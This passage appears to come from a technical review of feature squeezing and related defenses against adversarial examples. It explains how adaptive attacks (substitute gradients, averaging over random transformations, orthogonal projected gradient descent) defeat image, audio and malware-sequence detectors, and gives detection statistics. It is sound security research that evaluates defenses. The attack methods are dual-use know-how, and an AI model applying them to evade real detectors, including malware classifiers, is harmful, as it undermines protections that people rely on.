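To get past a shattered gradient, the attacker runs the defense unchanged when computing the prediction, but substitutes a smoother function when computing the gradient. If a transformation $s$ leaves an image looking nearly the same, the simplest substitute is no transformation at all:

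$$\nabla_x f(s(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=s(x)}$$

For example, the 4-bit filter rounds a pixel value of 0.61 to 0.60. The true gradient is zero because a slight change to the pixel doesn't change the rounded value. The attacker instead computes how the network's error would change if the rounded value changed, and shifts the original pixel in the direction that increases the error. After enough upward steps, the pixel passes 0.633 and the rounded value jumps to 0.667. Each step is only approximately right, so the attack usually needs more steps.

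The attack by Athalye and colleagues still runs the prediction through the real defense. When they used the substitute for the prediction too, the attack became many times less effective against one defense and useless against another. The attack by He and colleagues also left the rounding out of the prediction while optimizing, so Xu and colleagues tested their final detector with a weaker technique.

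Against a random defense, the attacker draws many random settings, computes the gradient for each and follows the average. This is legitimate because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

where $t$ is a randomly drawn transformation. For exploding or vanishing gradients, the attacker can describe the image through a different set of variables, chosen so that the defense leaves the resulting images alone and the gradient need not pass through its loop.

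Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, coarsens pixel values much as bit-depth reduction does. It replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The attack in the paper that proposed the encoding left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy when each value could change by up to 0.031. An attack using the substitute gradient reduced accuracy to 0%.

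### Bit-depth reduction under attack

The defense closest to feature squeezing is in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), which took bit-depth reduction directly from Xu's group. The paper tested five transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction to 3 bits, JPEG compression, total variance minimization, and image quilting. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits them. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a library of clean images. The network classifies the transformed image, and there is no detector.

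The attacker in these tests was static, because it knew the network's weights but not the transformation. When Guo and colleagues retrained networks on transformed images and attacked those networks, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defenses. The other three transformations achieved up to 50% accuracy on adversarial images.

Guo and colleagues also doubted the other squeezers. They judged median filtering likely to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They expected deterministic methods, including bit-depth reduction and non-local means, to be weaker than total variance minimization and quilting, which are random and hard to differentiate. Median filtering, bit-depth reduction and non-local means are the only types of squeezer in the final version of feature squeezing.

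Athalye and colleagues then defeated the methods Guo's group considered strong. They used the substitute gradient against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, averaging against cropping, and both against the remaining two. Every targeted attack succeeded, and accuracy under the strongest defense fell to 0%. They gave no separate figure for bit-depth reduction. Their summary table and text give different distortion limits, so it is unclear how small the changes were.

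Feature squeezing detects static attacks mainly because squeezing restores the right label, but an attacker who knows about the defense can find images on which a transformation like rounding does not restore it.

### Warning signs in the authors' reply

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack has failed because of poor gradients and not because the defense is strong:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
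- Attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger distortion limit does not raise the success rate.
- With no distortion limit, the success rate stays below 100%.

They did not apply the list to feature squeezing. The comparison that follows is an analysis of the figures in Xu and colleagues' reply.

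With no limit on changes, the adaptive attack succeeded between 24% and 68% of the time, depending on the target. An attacker with that freedom could replace the original digit with a real image of another class. The detector accepts about 96% of clean digits, so this trivial attack would work about 96% of the time on the first try, and a second image would work in most of the remaining cases. An optimizer that succeeds only 24% of the time is therefore searching poorly. Xu and colleagues got their 1% and 0% figures by clipping the output of this same search, so those figures are unreliable for the same reason.

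The other signs are absent or untested. Attacks succeeded more often as the distortion limit rose, as they should. On CIFAR-10, one-step FGSM evaded the detector more often than iterative BIM, but this isn't a warning sign because neither attack was designed to evade the detector. The reply includes no random search or attack through a copied model.

Xu and colleagues also noted that the adaptive attack took about 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. Athalye and colleagues reject attack time as a measure of security. They wrote that if an attack takes one second on one defense and ten seconds on another that is equally robust, the robustness "has not increased".

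A copy of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* on Carlini's website adds that stopping one particular attack, for example by adjusting a setting, does not imply robustness, and that the modified defense needs a new adaptive attack. Xu and colleagues did run one against the randomized cutoff, optimizing against three fixed cutoffs. Cihang Xie and colleagues had similarly tested their own defense, which randomly resizes and pads each image, with an attack on a small set of fixed patterns. Accuracy under that attack was 32.8%, and they dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the small attack had overfit to its patterns, and they reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging over newly drawn patterns. The same change would probably improve on the 47% that Xu's group obtained with three cutoffs, though neither group tested it.

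### What a detector adds

The analogy with input transformations is imperfect. To defeat Guo's defense, an attacker only needs the network to misclassify the transformed image. To defeat feature squeezing, the attacker also needs the network's predictions on the squeezed and unsqueezed images to match. Fewer images satisfy both conditions, and the nearest of them may be farther from the original. The attacks on Guo's defense do not show how much farther.

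A defense is also harder to test when an attack must meet a second condition, fooling the detector as well as the classifier. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Attackers usually minimize a weighted sum of a term for the classifier and a term for the detector, but the right weight is unknown and may change during a single search. With a bad weight, the attack can use its distortion to make the detector less and less suspicious of an image that the classifier still labels correctly. In feature squeezing, the predictions for the squeezed and unsqueezed versions of such an image would match perfectly and all be correct.

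Their remedy is to work on one condition at a time. At each step, the attack follows the classifier's gradient if the classifier does not give the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does. A refined version removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other condition.

With these attacks, Bryniarski and colleagues broke four detectors published between 2019 and 2021, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 0% in each case and leaving the detector worse than random guessing. One of the four, the Honeypot defense, plants weaknesses in a network as bait and watches for inputs that exploit them. The paper that introduced it reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, but the new attack succeeded every time within the same distortion limit, at a 5% false positive rate.

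The attacks on similar defenses show that the existing adaptive results are weak evidence of feature squeezing's security, because He's attack uses the same kind of weighted sum that misled the testers of later detectors. These attacks do not prove that a stronger attack would defeat the final version of feature squeezing within a reasonable limit.

### Detection and classification

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying adversarial examples correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it can be. Suppose a detector is robust up to distance $\varepsilon$ on some image, meaning that it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$. Then one can build a classifier, with no option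 to reject, that correctly labels every version within $\varepsilon/2$.

The construction is short. The new classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of some clean image $x$.

1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, use its label. The label is correct because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image that it accepts. There must be one, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it.
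3. Use the label of whatever image the search finds. That image is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so its label is correct too.

The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including L0, L2 and L-infinity. It requires the detector to withstand every possible attack within $\varepsilon$, and it counts rejecting a clean image as an error. Its main weakness is that the search in the second step is far too slow to run on a real network, so the theorem doesn't produce a usable classifier. Someone could object that a slow but remarkably robust classifier might well exist. Tramèr replied that researchers know of no way to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the evidence suggests the obstacle is a shortage of training data. The construction needs no more data than the detector did.

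Tramèr used the result to check the plausibility of 14 published detectors, including feature squeezing. For each, he estimated the share of images it would handle correctly if its published results held against every attack, and compared that with the share for the best robust classifier at half the distance. For feature squeezing on ImageNet, the published results imply at least 67% at an L2 distance of 1.0, while the best classifier reached 54% at 0.5. The implied share exceeded the best classifier's for 12 of the 14 detectors, sometimes by much more. For one CIFAR-10 detector, it was 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier.

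Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or their published results overstate what they can withstand. Tramèr considered the second more likely, mainly because most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that did not adapt to them. That applies to feature squeezing on ImageNet, where Xu and colleagues ran no adaptive attack. The theorem still allows a weaker claim, since a detector that handled 54% of images at a distance of 1.0 would be consistent with the best classifiers of the time.

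## Later use as a baseline and adaptation to audio and malware

### Feature squeezing as a baseline

Researchers who propose a new detector often compare it with feature squeezing. The most detailed comparison is a survey, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, in which Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) tested eight detectors, including one of their own, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). All the attacks were untargeted, and none was designed to evade the detectors.

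They ran feature squeezing with 1-bit rounding and a 2-by-2 median filter on MNIST. On all three color datasets they used 5-bit rounding, the same median filter and non-local means, with identical settings throughout. They set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. These are the average detection rates for attacks on the classifier itself, attacks on a copy of it, and attacks that use only its outputs:

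| Dataset | Classifier attacked directly | Attack on a copy | Outputs only | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6% | 95.1% | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.9% | 44.5% | 47.9% | 5.1% |
| SVHN | 35.1% | 33.4% | 75.1% | 5.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.6% | 24.9% | 27.8% | 5.3% |

The MNIST figures are close to the original 98%, but the CIFAR-10 figures are about half the original 85%. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. The original average was based mostly on targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, which the detector caught most reliably. In the survey, the detector caught only 56% of untargeted Carlini-Wagner L-infinity examples on CIFAR-10.

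Projected gradient descent evaded the detector far more often. When the attack could change each CIFAR-10 pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the detector caught 8.2% of the successful examples. At 16 steps it caught only 0.2%, less than the 5% of clean photographs it flagged, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

The detector's misses seem to result more from the network's confidence in its wrong answers than from the size of the distortions. Aldahdooh and colleagues blamed large distortions, which the squeezers are not designed to remove. But with the same 8-step limit, the detector caught 46% of the examples that they had computed on a copy of the network. An attack on a copy is less likely to push an image deep into the wrong class of the real network, so the real network is less likely to be confident in its error.

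The survey's ranking of detectors is harder to interpret because their false positive rates differed. NIC, which trains a separate model of normal behavior for each layer of the network, caught 79% of direct attacks on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 10% of clean images. MagNet caught only 10% of the attacks but flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. The survey also left out MagNet's reconstruction step.

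Feature squeezing is a weaker detector than NIC, but it remains in use partly because NIC is harder to run. Aldahdooh's group found NIC too complex to include in the tests with copied networks. Feature squeezing needs no training and almost no extra storage, though with three squeezers the classifier has to process four versions of each image. Its filters are fixed, and its code is public in EvadeML-Zoo. Aldahdooh's group chose detectors for its survey partly because their code was available, and it included feature squeezing in its own public test framework, which makes the method even easier to run.

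Later comparisons sometimes use only part of the method. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) used only the 2-by-2 median filter, with a threshold that 20% of clean training images exceeded. This is close to the simple detector in the May 2017 note. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy in telling clean images from adversarial ones ranged from 50% to 88.5%, depending on the attack. It ranked second of five detectors on six of thirteen attacks, but on three of those six it did little better than guessing.

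The new detector scored between 85.7% and 98.0%. Like feature squeezing, it coarsens pixels. It rounds each one to a nearby prime number, using secret bits to decide whether to round up or down. It then compares the image's nearest neighbors in the network's feature space with its nearest neighbors among the rounded images. Some of its lead over feature squeezing may reflect the baseline's settings. The baseline lacked two of the three squeezers, and a detector that flags 20% of clean images cannot exceed 90% accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images.

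Kaul and colleagues also tested their detector against adaptive attackers who knew everything except the secret bits, and it still detected 84% to 90% of attacks. They reported no adaptive test of feature squeezing, so their comparison of the two detectors covers only static attacks.

*KoALA* (2025) compared its detector with feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, using attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. Feature squeezing had low detection rates for both FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. It was already known to be weak against FGSM, but the original paper had reported high detection rates for Carlini-Wagner. This difference again suggests that the baseline's performance depends heavily on how researchers set up the attack.

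A third recent comparison, *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), applied feature squeezing to models that answer questions about images. Their answers do not come from a fixed list of classes, so the paper changed the detection score to measure how much an answer's grade against the correct answer rose or fell when the image was transformed. An operator does not know the correct answer in advance, so this score can measure a model's sensitivity in an experiment but could not screen real inputs.

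A new detector that outperforms feature squeezing in tests like these catches more of the chosen static attacks at the chosen thresholds. Feature squeezing is a weak baseline on color images, because ordinary projected gradient descent already evades it. The tests also provide little evidence of how the new detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Speech recognition

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* lists restriction to image classifiers as a main limitation of filter-based detectors. Although the particular filters work only on images, the underlying idea can be applied to other kinds of data. Xu and colleagues suggested that lowering the sampling rate of a recording could do for sound what squeezers do for images.

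The squeezing methods used on images have close analogues in audio. A typical speech recording is a list of 16,000 numbers per second, each with about 65,000 possible values. Rounding those numbers reduces their bit depth, and a median filter can slide along the list as it does across an image. Keeping only every second number discards the highest frequencies, which a listener usually doesn't need.

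Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried all three transformations, along with an autoencoder modeled on MagNet's, in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, presented at ICLR 2019. They used the transformations to clean the audio before recognition and did not compare predictions.

Rounding each number in a recording to a multiple of 256 cut the success rate of static attacks from 84% to 2.1% on a system that recognizes single words such as "yes" and "stop". Accuracy on clean recordings fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%. The attack had changed each number by at most 5, which was rarely enough to change the rounded value. The autoencoder was the weakest of the four methods. On full sentences, it made the transcripts of clean recordings much worse and failed to recover the original words from attacked ones.

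Yang and colleagues then adapted a speech-to-text attack by Carlini and Wagner, which makes a recording transcribe as a phrase of the attacker's choice. To defeat rounding to multiples of $q$, they restricted the attack to changes that were themselves multiples of $q$. If $Q$ is the rounding operation and $\delta$ a whole number,

$$Q(x + q\delta) = Q(x) + q\delta$$

so the rounding leaves the attacker's change intact. Down-sampling and average smoothing let gradients through, and for the median filter the attack sent the gradient back to whichever value was the median. The adaptive attacks succeeded on 90% to 100% of the recordings, with 50 from each of two datasets.

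The adaptive attacks added louder noise than the static attack. Yang's group measured the noise's peak in decibels relative to the peak of the recording, where more negative values are quieter. The static attack averaged about −36 dB, the attacks on smoothing and down-sampling between −21 and −26 dB, and the attack on rounding about −10 dB, a peak roughly 20 times as high as in the static attack. Rounding therefore pushed the noise above the range of −15 to −45 dB that the researchers called tolerable to listeners.

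An alternative detector checks whether a transcript is consistent over time. It transcribes the first half of a recording on its own and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript. In one example, the full transcript of a clean recording began "then good bye said the rats", and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps". An adversarial version was transcribed as "hey google", but its first half alone gave "he is".

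Like feature squeezing, the time check looks for prediction inconsistency, but it cuts the recording short instead of squeezing it. Yang's group measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random adversarial recording scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The time check reached 0.93 to 0.94 against the static speech-to-text attack.

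Several adaptive attacks on the time check failed, but one that optimized the whole recording and its first half together reduced the AUC to 0.61 when the detector also used the first half. When the detector chose the cutting point at random, the AUC rose to 0.79 against an attack on three cutting points. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) report in *WaveGuard* that other researchers later always fooled the check, with little added noise, by including several cutting points in the attack.

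### Comparing transcripts

WaveGuard is closer to feature squeezing. It transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and flags the recording as adversarial if the transcripts differ too much. It measures the difference by the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. If a recording is transcribed as "browse to evil dot com" but its transformed version is transcribed as "how is the weather", most of the characters differ and the rate is high.

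Hussain and colleagues tested rounding, down-sampling and a filter that quiets very high and very low frequencies. They also tested two transformations that rebuild the recording from a compact description of speech:

- Mel extraction and inversion keeps the strength of each frequency band, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. It discards the phase, which describes how the sound waves line up in time, and has to estimate it when rebuilding the sound.
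- Linear predictive coding models the voice as a simple source of sound passing through a filter that represents the vocal tract. It keeps the filter's settings and rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through them.

WaveGuard's detectors were right 95% to 100% of the time against three static attacks that aimed for a particular phrase. Their accuracy was 83% to 92% against a fourth attack, which used a single noise pattern to garble any recording. Each test used about 100 recordings. Unlike the final version of feature squeezing, WaveGuard set its thresholds using adversarial recordings as well as clean ones.

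Their adaptive attacker knew the whole defense and pushed the transcripts of both the original and the transformed recording toward the same target phrase, the approach that the dropout episode suggests for attacking feature squeezing. The researchers handled rounding and filtering with the same substitute gradient that Athalye's group used, and wrote differentiable versions of the other three transformations.

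| Transformation | Mean largest change to a sample | Relative loudness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB | not applicable |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Down-sampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Mel | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| Mel | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |

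The attack defeated the three simple transformations with fairly quiet noise. To defeat the two speech-based ones, it needed changes more than 25 times as large as those that fool an undefended system. The researchers explain that these transformations keep only the parts of the signal that carry speech, so an attacker has to place the change there. A speech attack must also produce the right output throughout the recording, not just one wrong label as in an image attack.

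The defense's strength depends partly on how much noise a listener would accept. Hussain's group used −31 dB as a reference point, roughly the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. By that standard, the attacks that broke the speech-based transformations are clearly audible, but both fall just within the range Yang's group called tolerable.

A stronger attack may also have been possible. With changes of up to 500, the attack on the Mel version produced the target phrase from the untransformed recording only 34% of the time, though a sixth of that change fooled the undefended system every time. The attack gave fixed, equal weights to its two goals. Bryniarski's group found that fixed weights can misdirect a search, so an attack that balanced the goals better might need less noise.

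### Sequence squeezing for malware

*Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) applied feature squeezing to malware, which Xu had worked on before images. Its classifiers take as input the sequence of API calls that a program makes while running. API calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data over a network. The classifiers process 140 calls at a time, each of one of 314 types.

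Rounding and smoothing make no sense for such data, because there is nothing halfway between opening a file and closing a network connection. Sequence squeezing instead merges calls that do similar jobs:

1. An algorithm called GloVe gives each type of call a list of 32 numbers, based on the calls that appear near it, so that calls used in similar ways get similar numbers.
2. The defender repeatedly merges the two closest types or groups until 157 remain, half the original number.
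3. In each group, the call nearest the group's average stands in for all the others.

The merged groups mostly made sense. They joined `GetUserNameA` with `GetUserNameW`, two versions of one function, and `socket` with `WSASocketA`, which both open a network connection. Cutting the vocabulary to a third merged unrelated calls and reduced the classifier's accuracy by 7%. Keeping two thirds of it gave the attacker more options and reduced detection by 5%.

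The unmodified classifier then scores both the original and the squeezed sequence. If its confidence in the two differs by more than 0.18, the detector treats the program as adversarial and therefore malicious. The threshold is the largest difference measured on any training program, so the detector raises no false alarms on the training set.

The attacks also had to change. A malware author cannot slightly alter a call to `WriteFile` the way an image attacker can slightly brighten a pixel, and removing a call might stop the program from working. The attacks in these tests therefore only added calls, up to 93 in each window of 140. Nobody looks at the sequence, so the added calls do not need to be invisible. Rosenberg and colleagues argued that attackers still face practical limits, because malware needs to act quickly and too many extra calls can themselves attract attention.

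The study used 500,000 programs, half of them malicious. It counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged the program or the classifier still labeled it malicious.

| Attacker | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Adds random calls | 99.1% |
| Static, with access to the classifier | 87.0% |
| Static, using a copy of the classifier | 48.6% |
| Adaptive | 38.8% |

The paper's abstract reports that its methods cut the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%. For sequence squeezing, this result holds only against a static attacker with full access to the classifier. An attacker with only a copy of the classifier succeeded much more often, perhaps because attacks that transfer between classifiers add calls resembling those of the original program, and squeezing changes such calls less. An attacker without access to the real classifier is also more realistic, so the 87% figure is optimistic even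 for static attacks.

The adaptive attacker added only calls that represent their own group, which squeezing leaves unchanged, just as rounding leaves multiples of $q$ unchanged in audio. The attacker worked on the original and squeezed sequences together and gave up after ten rounds. Sequence squeezing still did better against its adaptive attacker than any other defense in the study. The next best, a set of nine classifiers, stopped 27%, and adversarial training stopped 11%.

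Rosenberg's group argued that even a partial defense helps against an attacker who needs one particular piece of malware to get through. But if the defense stops 38.8% of attempts and the outcomes are independent, an attacker with three suitable programs would get at least one through about 94% of the time. The defense requires little extra computation. It makes one pass over the training data to build the groups and runs the classifier twice per input. Accuracy on ordinary programs fell from 91.8% to 90.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.89% to 0.99%.

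### What carried over and what had to change

WaveGuard and sequence squeezing both keep feature squeezing's comparison of predictions and leave the model unmodified. The measure of disagreement changed less for malware than it first appears. If a two-class classifier gives an input the probability $p$ of being malicious and its squeezed version the probability $p'$, the L1 distance is

$$|p - p'| + |(1-p) - (1-p')| = 2\,|p - p'|$$

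so a threshold of 0.18 on the difference in confidence is the same as 0.36 on feature squeezing's scale from 0 to 2. Speech needed a new measure, because a transcript is a string of variable length and not a list of class probabilities. The character error rate also ignores how confident the model is, so a change that lowers its confidence without altering the transcript goes unnoticed.

Squeezers such as rounding and down-sampling transferred directly to audio, but adaptive attackers defeated them with fairly quiet noise. Squeezers based on how people produce and hear speech held up better. For malware, no image filter could be reused, and the defender had to learn from data which calls are interchangeable.
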